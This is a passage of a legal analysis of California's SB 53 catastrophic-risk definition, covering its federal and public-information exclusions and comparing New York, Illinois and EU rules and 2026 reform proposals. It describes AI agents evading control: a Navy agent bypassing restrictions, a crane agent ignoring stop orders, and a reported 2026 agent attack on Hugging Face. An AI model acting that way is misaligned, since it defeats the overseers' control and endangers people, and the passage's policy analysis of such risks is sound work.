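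A state also may not discriminate against the federal government or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium plant in Washington State. The law presumed that certain illnesses came from the work, which made claims much easier to win. Washington had no such rule for comparable state or private workers at the site, and the federal government would bear the cost. Congress had let states apply their compensation laws on federal land, but it hadn't clearly allowed them to single out federal contractors.

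However, states may generally hold federal contractors to the same neutral laws as everyone else, even if the government ends up paying more. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed New Mexico to tax companies that managed and maintained nuclear weapons laboratories, because the companies were separate from the federal government.

SB 53 is neutral in this sense because it regulates developers regardless of who their customers are and gives no orders to federal agencies. Without the exclusion, California could probably still have required a company to assess what might happen when the Army uses its model, so the exclusion seems broader than the Constitution requires.

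A company could object that its framework must also describe mitigations, which it must then apply, and that a filter blocking a soldier's request interferes with a military operation. This objection is fair for some mitigations but much weaker against a duty to assess a risk and write about it, and the company chooses its own mitigations anyway.

### Contractors and the developer's own work

The act doesn't specify whether a contractor's work is activity "of" the federal government. These are the likely answers, none of which a court appears to have tested:

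| Who uses the model | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| Army officers, on Army computers | Yes, if the activity is lawful |
| A contractor's staff, carrying out the Army's instructions | Probably |
| A contractor, for its own payroll | No |
| The developer's engineers, running an operation that the Army directs | Unclear |
| The developer, training a special version for the Army | Probably not for accidents in training, but yes for the Army's later lawful use |
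| A California agency or a foreign army | No |

The narrow reading, under which only federal bodies and their employees count, has some support in the text. Legislators dealt with federal contracts in a separate provision, section 5(d), which applies only when a contract and the act conflict. If everything a developer did under a federal contract were federal activity, that provision would be needed much less often. Legislators also could have written "activity by or on behalf of the federal government" but did not.

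Federal agencies do much of their work through contractors, and the risk from an operation hardly depends on who employs the person carrying it out. A sensible test is whether the agency or the contractor decides what happens. If the agency chooses the target and the method and the contractor carries out the order, the activity is the government's in any ordinary sense.

The developer's part is harder to separate, because the definition covers only harm to which the developer's own activity contributes. The exclusion must at least cover harm that results from an agency's lawful use of the model. A critic could argue that the risk from a military use comes from the developer's decision to supply the model, but on that reading the exclusion would remove nothing. The exclusion needn't cover harm that arises before the agency receives the model, such as an escape during training on the company's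 own servers.

### Federal contracts, federal law and secrets

Two further provisions protect federal interests. Both are law but uncodified, meaning they are in the act but not in the Business and Professions Code. The first, section 5(d), keeps a version of the contract clause from the July 2025 bill. According to AGORA's text, the act doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer.

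"Strictly" suggests that the developer can't obey both the act and the contract. If a contract forbids a company to reveal that a model exists, the company can't publish a transparency report about it, so the duty to publish doesn't apply. The duty still applies if the contract only makes the report awkward or expensive. Because the act exempts the company only "to the extent" of the conflict, the company would still have to comply for its other models.

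A company could ask an agency for a secrecy clause in order to avoid the act. Section 5(d) requires the agency to agree to the clause, but not to have a good reason for it. The contract must also be between the agency and the developer. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has supplied models to the Defense Department through other companies' platforms. A secrecy clause between the department and one of those companies wouldn't seem to count, even if the company passed the same terms on to Anthropic.

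Section 5(e) provides that the act doesn't apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Federal law can preempt state law when Congress expressly displaces it, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A state can't opt out of preemption, so section 5(e) adds almost nothing beyond making clear that the rest of the act should survive if federal law displaces part of it.

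A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, or to comply with federal law. Redaction reduces the developer's duties less than the exclusion does, because the developer must still make the assessment and keep the full text. Legislators could have relied on redaction alone if secrecy had been their only concern.

The redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes, not incident reports or the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state. Cal OES must restrict the material on internal use to staff who need to know it, but that doesn't ensure that those staff have federal security clearances. A developer with classified information would have to leave it out of these filings under federal secrecy law and rely on section 5(e).

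### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought Anthropic over which lawful uses a company may prohibit. According to the undisputed facts in the order of the District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first. On the second, he argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still be one that Anthropic thought it should refuse.

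Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, but the company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers from sensitive systems.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on, because commanders then can't be sure of it.

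Hegseth used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, and the courts have split over them:

- On 27 August, the federal district court in San Francisco set aside the designation under the first statute. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk notes that the department may still drop Anthropic by lawful means.
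- On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the panel, unlike the district court, didn't require any malicious intent. It was enough that Claude might reasonably prove unreliable in an operation.

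The second designation therefore stands, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the other case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

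SB 53 played no part in the dispute, and neither of the uses Anthropic refused fits its definition of catastrophic risk well. Mass surveillance isn't one of the three listed behaviours and doesn't normally kill anybody or destroy property. Autonomous killing is on the list only if it would be murder had a human done it, and a lawful killing in war isn't murder. So the definition would leave out most lawful autonomous warfare even without the federal exclusion. The exclusion matters more for cyberattacks, which are on the list whether or not they are crimes.

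An "all lawful uses" clause could still affect a developer's duties under SB 53. The clause doesn't by itself conflict with the act, because a company can permit every lawful use and still assess the risks. But if the company promises in its published framework to block autonomous cyberattacks for every customer, and its contract with the department forbids such blocks, the contract strictly conflicts with the act, which requires the company to comply with its own framework. Section 5(d) would then release the company from that promise for that customer. Amending the framework would be wiser, since a promise that the company knows it won't keep could become a misleading statement.

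### Who decides what is lawful

The act doesn't specify which law determines whether federal activity is "lawful". Federal law must count. California law probably doesn't, because the state could then narrow the exclusion by outlawing federal operations, which the Constitution wouldn't allow. It's unclear whether international law counts. Breaking a supplier's usage policy is a breach of contract, which doesn't ordinarily make a government operation unlawful. An agency could therefore ignore a supplier's restrictions and still be within the exclusion.

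The developer judges before release whether the exclusion applies, often with very little information. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see what the Defense Department types into Claude and can't alter or shut down a model once it has supplied it. The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so the risk from foreseeable unlawful use by an agency remains part of the definition. A developer that presumed agencies obey the law and never considered that risk would be ignoring the word "lawful."

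After an incident, the government's own lawyers will usually be the first to call an operation lawful, and judges may never examine a secret operation. Even public disputes take time to resolve. Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March 2026, and the two rulings came 177 and 206 days later, long after the 15 days a developer has to report a critical safety incident.

Suppose a military AI agent causes $2 billion of damage, the developer treats the operation as lawful and reports nothing, and a court rules 18 months later that the operation was illegal. Courts normally treat such a ruling as stating what the law already was, so the exclusion would never have applied and the developer should have reported harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the court ruled, and that the 15-day reporting period began then. That seems fair if it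 had no earlier reason to doubt that the operation was lawful. The act's good-faith defence wouldn't help, because it covers false statements, not missing reports, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

### A laboratory, a cyber operation and an escape

If scientists at a federal laboratory use a frontier model to help design part of a nuclear warhead, the model gives expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, which the definition lists. But Congress authorises and funds the work, so the exclusion should apply.

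However, contractors run most of these laboratories. A company whose partners include the University of California manages Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, for the Department of Energy. If contractors' work never counted as federal activity, the exclusion would not cover much of the country's nuclear weapons research. This is a strong argument for applying it to contractors who carry out an agency's programme.

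The word "lawful" limits the exclusion. Federal criminal law prohibits developing biological weapons but allows protective research, so the exclusion would cover work on a vaccine but not a secret offensive programme. A scientist who sold the model's answers to a terrorist group wouldn't be carrying out federal activity, so the exclusion wouldn't apply.

Suppose a Navy unit tells an agent to disable a foreign air-defence network and leaves it running overnight. The attack spreads to civilian power companies and does $3 billion of damage. The attack meets the harm threshold and had no meaningful human oversight, so whether the risk counts as catastrophic depends on the exclusion. If the orders were lawful, the risk came from lawful federal activity, even though nobody intended the damage to spread. If the unit had told the agent to stay out of civilian networks and the agent bypassed that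 restriction, the agent was also evading its user's control.

It is unclear whether the exclusion covers an AI agent that escapes federal control. If an agent operating cranes at a naval shipyard kept moving loads after staff ordered it to stop, a developer could argue that the risk came from the Navy's lawful decision to use the agent. The better answer is probably that the Navy's activity ended when it lost control, because the agent was doing what the Navy had tried to prevent. The Legislature also named loss of control as a danger in its findings. But the words "risk from" are loose enough to support the developer's reading.

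Whether the exclusion applies affects incident reporting only in some cases. If the crane breaks a worker's arm, the developer must report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, because that kind of incident doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. If the crane wrecks a $2 billion submarine and hurts nobody, the developer has to report only if the harm came from a catastrophic risk, or if the agent had deceived the developer in the way the act describes. The exclusion could then determine whether the developer must report the incident.

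The developer's 15 days also don't begin until it discovers the injury. SB 53 doesn't require the Navy to tell the developer or the state, and a contract that forbids the developer from disclosing accidents would strictly conflict with the reporting duty. The state might then learn of the injury only if the worker reported it.

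## Other ways to draw the limits: New York, Illinois, the European Union and California's 2026 proposals

New York and Illinois have adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity, so three states now share most of the uncertainties in California's wording. The European Union (EU) drew its limits differently. In autumn 2026, California's government proposed large additions to SB 53, but these mostly concern what companies must report and who checks them.

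### How New York came to use California's definition

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act aimed to prevent "critical harm", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. That meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, "caused or materially enabled" in one of a few catastrophic ways.

The original bill also covered near misses much more broadly, requiring reports even when nobody had been hurt. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that developers had 72 hours to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to the National Law Review, the listed kinds of event included the escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model, and a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls.

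Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced all of this before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole article and substitutes one that follows SB 53 closely. The definition, the three exclusions and the four kinds of critical safety incident match California's almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster also concludes, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, that the two states use the same definition. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

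New York kept some differences that affect how the definition works in practice. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that discounts public information when it sets a threshold would find it harder to leave that out of a detailed description. The act also authorizes the Department of Financial Services to make rules, and the department could sensibly use that authority to explain "substantially similar form," although its rule couldn't contradict the statute.

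### Illinois adds auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also repeats California's definition and exclusions. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 2028.

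From then on, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. An outsider could then see for the first time how a company uses the exclusions. But the duties the auditor checks depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. If a company leaves out weapons advice because every fact is public, the auditor can call that a violation only if it decides that the exclusion doesn't apply.

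Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but its protections cover only dangers from frontier models, because they use the main definition of catastrophic risk. California's Labor Code covers dangers from foundation models of any size. An Illinois employee who warns that a smaller model could help somebody make a weapon would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Even identical words can have different effects in different states. The second listed behaviour includes conduct that would be "assault" if a human committed it, and each state presumably defines assault by its own criminal law. In Illinois, assault means making somebody reasonably expect to be struck. Injuring them is a separate crime, battery, which isn't on the list. In New York, recklessly injuring somebody is assault. If a model running a hospital ward ignored alarms in a way that would be reckless in a person,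 and sixty patients suffered serious injuries, New York's list might cover its conduct but Illinois's might not.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois statutes "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Companies will probably write one framework for all three states. A court's reading of an exclusion in one state won't bind courts in the other two, but it is likely to influence them. A company that wants a single framework would also have a reason to follow the strictest reading.

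### The European alternative

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

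The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four specified risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, signatories assess whether a model could enable them, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or increasing the harm they could do.

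The Code has no exclusion for public information. A developer can still cite public sources as evidence that the risk is small, since a model that only repeats a textbook does little to lower barriers, but public availability alone doesn't end the assessment.

The AI Act's exclusion for governments is broader than SB 53's because it applies whichever country uses the AI system. It is also narrower, because it covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes rather than every lawful government activity. A model that helps a ministry run its payroll, for example, is not excluded. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to the underlying models, so a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has to assess it.

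The table compares the four texts:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Same | Same | No figure |
| Causal wording | Developer's activity "will materially contribute" | Same | Same | Model could enable attacks; for incident reports, the model led to the harm directly or indirectly |
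| Public information | Exclusion for information available in substantially similar form from something other than a foundation model | Same | Same | No exclusion |
| Government activity | Exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government | Same | Same | AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Events without death or injury | Report only if a catastrophic risk caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if a model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Report serious cybersecurity breaches, serious harm to property and some other harms; no general duty for near misses |
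| Deadline for reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The deadlines also start at different times. A California developer might argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it knows that its model materially contributed. Illinois mostly rules out that argument, because its 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. New York's text is less clear, because it mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief without specifying which applies if they come on different days.

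### The same three dangers under each text

Suppose a model coaches a beginner through making a toxic gas that could seriously injure sixty people, using only facts from open sources. In all three states, the law's coverage of this risk depends on whether a court compares each fact with public sources or looks at the assistance as a whole. Under the European Code, the developer has to ask how much easier the model makes the attack.

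The trials that compared novices with and without a model measure something close to that, and their results could still help the developer. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, for example, people with models completed the core tasks no more often than people without them. So removing the public-information exclusion wouldn't bring every chemistry answer within the law, but developers would need better evidence than a list of public sources.

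The gap is wider for cyberattacks. In all three states, an attack that a person carries out on a model's advice is outside the definition, however much damage it causes. The European Code has no condition about human oversight, so a developer has to consider how much its model helps a skilled hacker who stays in charge. This may be the most useful difference in the European text for the next few years, because people direct many of the most serious attacks.

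The reporting rules differ most clearly on loss of control. The wording that all three states now share probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach calls for a report within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The attack looks like such a breach, provided that the AI Act covered the models involved.

New York's original text would probably have covered the July attack too, because hundreds of agents got past their developer's controls and showed what such agents can do. New York dropped that text less than four months before the attack. Neither version was in force in July, so the amendments didn't deprive the state of a report on the attack, but they removed the best American precedent for the kind of reporting that California now wants.

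### What California's government proposed

In September 2026, after the agents' attacks became public, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to a CalMatters story on the KPBS site, he asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their frameworks, and a way to shut down dangerous models. He also asked how to widen incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

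That last request would change the definition of a critical safety incident, not the definition of catastrophic risk. The simplest amendment would delete the words that limit loss of control to cases causing death or bodily injury. The three exclusions don't apply to loss-of-control incidents, so a developer couldn't use them to avoid reporting an escape.

The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, bears the date 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from Cal OES and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, presents it as a break with the voluntary approach of the federal government. Its main proposals are that:

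- the state, and not the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
- independent bodies should test models during training, development and deployment;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

CalMatters adds that the state report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators had removed contractors from SB 53 in September 2025. Neither the press release nor CalMatters' list of recommendations includes a change to the definition of catastrophic risk or its exclusions.

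The 48-hour deadline would be the shortest of the three states', but whether reports arrived sooner would depend on when the 48 hours began. Suppose a developer has good reason on Monday at 9 a.m. to think its model injured somebody, and confirms it on Friday at 9 a.m. Illinois would require a report by Thursday at 9 a.m. If California kept "discovering" as the trigger, and a court took that to mean confirming, the report would be due on Sunday at 9 a.m.

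The definition could also become more important without changing. Suppose legislators let the state shut down a model only if it posed a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. If the state then ordered a company to withdraw a model that was guiding people through making a nerve agent, the company could ask a judge to lift the order, arguing that each separate fact was already public. The public-information exclusion, which now mostly affects what a company has to assess and write down, could in that case determine whether the model stayed online.

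A broader trigger would avoid this problem. CalMatters describes the power as applying to systems that officials "deem dangerous" when companies refuse to contain them, which sounds broader than SB 53's term. But a power that depended mainly on officials' judgment would probably face more legal challenges, so legislators might prefer to borrow an existing definition.

The cap on recursive self-improvement has a similar problem. Designing a better AI model isn't one of the three listed behaviours, however dangerous the result might be. A company can cover the danger in its framework if it expects the new model to evade control or help with a weapon. The state report would have developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would give the state information before anyone had to connect that work to one of the listed behaviours.

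### Replies from the industry and its critics

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the discussion on independent evaluation move forward. The outlet does not quote him on the shutdown power or the shorter deadline. Cuéllar co-led the working group whose 2025 advice on marginal risk shaped SB 53, so his view carries some weight, though he now works for a company that the rules would bind.

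Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will accept third-party monitoring, which makes a requirement for independent evaluation easier to pass, but they may still disagree with the state over the details. Rif Saurous, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. The state report therefore suggests that legislators consider having state officials assign evaluators. An evaluator who didn't depend on a company for work would also be freer to disagree with that company's use of an exclusion.

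A 48-hour deadline would strengthen the trade associations' 2025 objection that a company may not have all the facts in time. But New York and Illinois both chose 72 hours, and they and California all accept amended reports. Companies could more fairly object to a loose definition of loss of control, because AI agents often disobey small instructions.

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects further reactions, all favorable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the incident reporting proposals very close to what he would have recommended, but added that much depends on the wording of a bill. He also noted that the state report leaves legislators to decide who selects and pays the evaluators. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, agreed with the recommendation that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make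 a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This change would affect which companies must write a framework, but not which risks the framework must cover.

### Two earlier critiques

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, is more cautious than the state report. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They would first make the existing duties work by settling which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports.

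Their summary doesn't call for a new definition or narrower exclusions. Besides fuller incident reporting, it asks California to prepare for recursive self-improvement.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits the evidence the law can gather. If companies need not assess attacks that people carry out with a model's help, their reports may contain little about those attacks, and legislators might wrongly conclude that the danger is small. The state would need other sources, such as government testing or voluntary disclosures, to learn how large the danger is.

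Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 more harshly in 2025, when it argued against using the act as the model for a federal law. It complained that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, no standards for what companies promise, no adequate way to keep up with the technology and no emergency powers. A company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply. The group also objected that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. That is true of the minimum standard, but a large developer that promises mitigations in its framework has to carry them out.

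The group argued that an agency should be able to adjust which models and developers a federal law covers, what frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report. That power wouldn't necessarily let the agency change what counts as a catastrophic risk. The group didn't criticize the definition or its exclusions.

The state report answers the complaints about verification, standards and emergencies fairly directly. The group had also called New York's bill a better model because it would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since replaced that bill with one similar to the text the group was criticising.

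### Who can reopen the definition

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 covers only which models and developers the act regulates. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the review as guidance on the "scope of entities" that the law covers. The department could recommend a lower computing threshold if a small model proved dangerous, but its mandate doesn't include the public-information exclusion or the billion-dollar threshold.

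New York and Illinois gave their agencies broader authority, letting them recommend updates to any part of their acts, including the definition. New York's office must report every year from 2028 and Illinois's agency from 2029, so if California doesn't act first, the earliest official proposal to change the shared wording could come from New York.

Any change in California needs a bill, so the state report's recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026. Newsom had floated a special session in September, and AVERI has urged him to call one or use his existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. He promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and shutdown authority, but did not mention the definition.

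Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53's original definition of catastrophic risk and accepted the September 2025 amendments, is leaving the state Senate for Congress. CalMatters reports that he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. A federal bill would also have to define catastrophic risk, and could either copy the wording that three states now share or revisit the changes that industry groups won in 2025.
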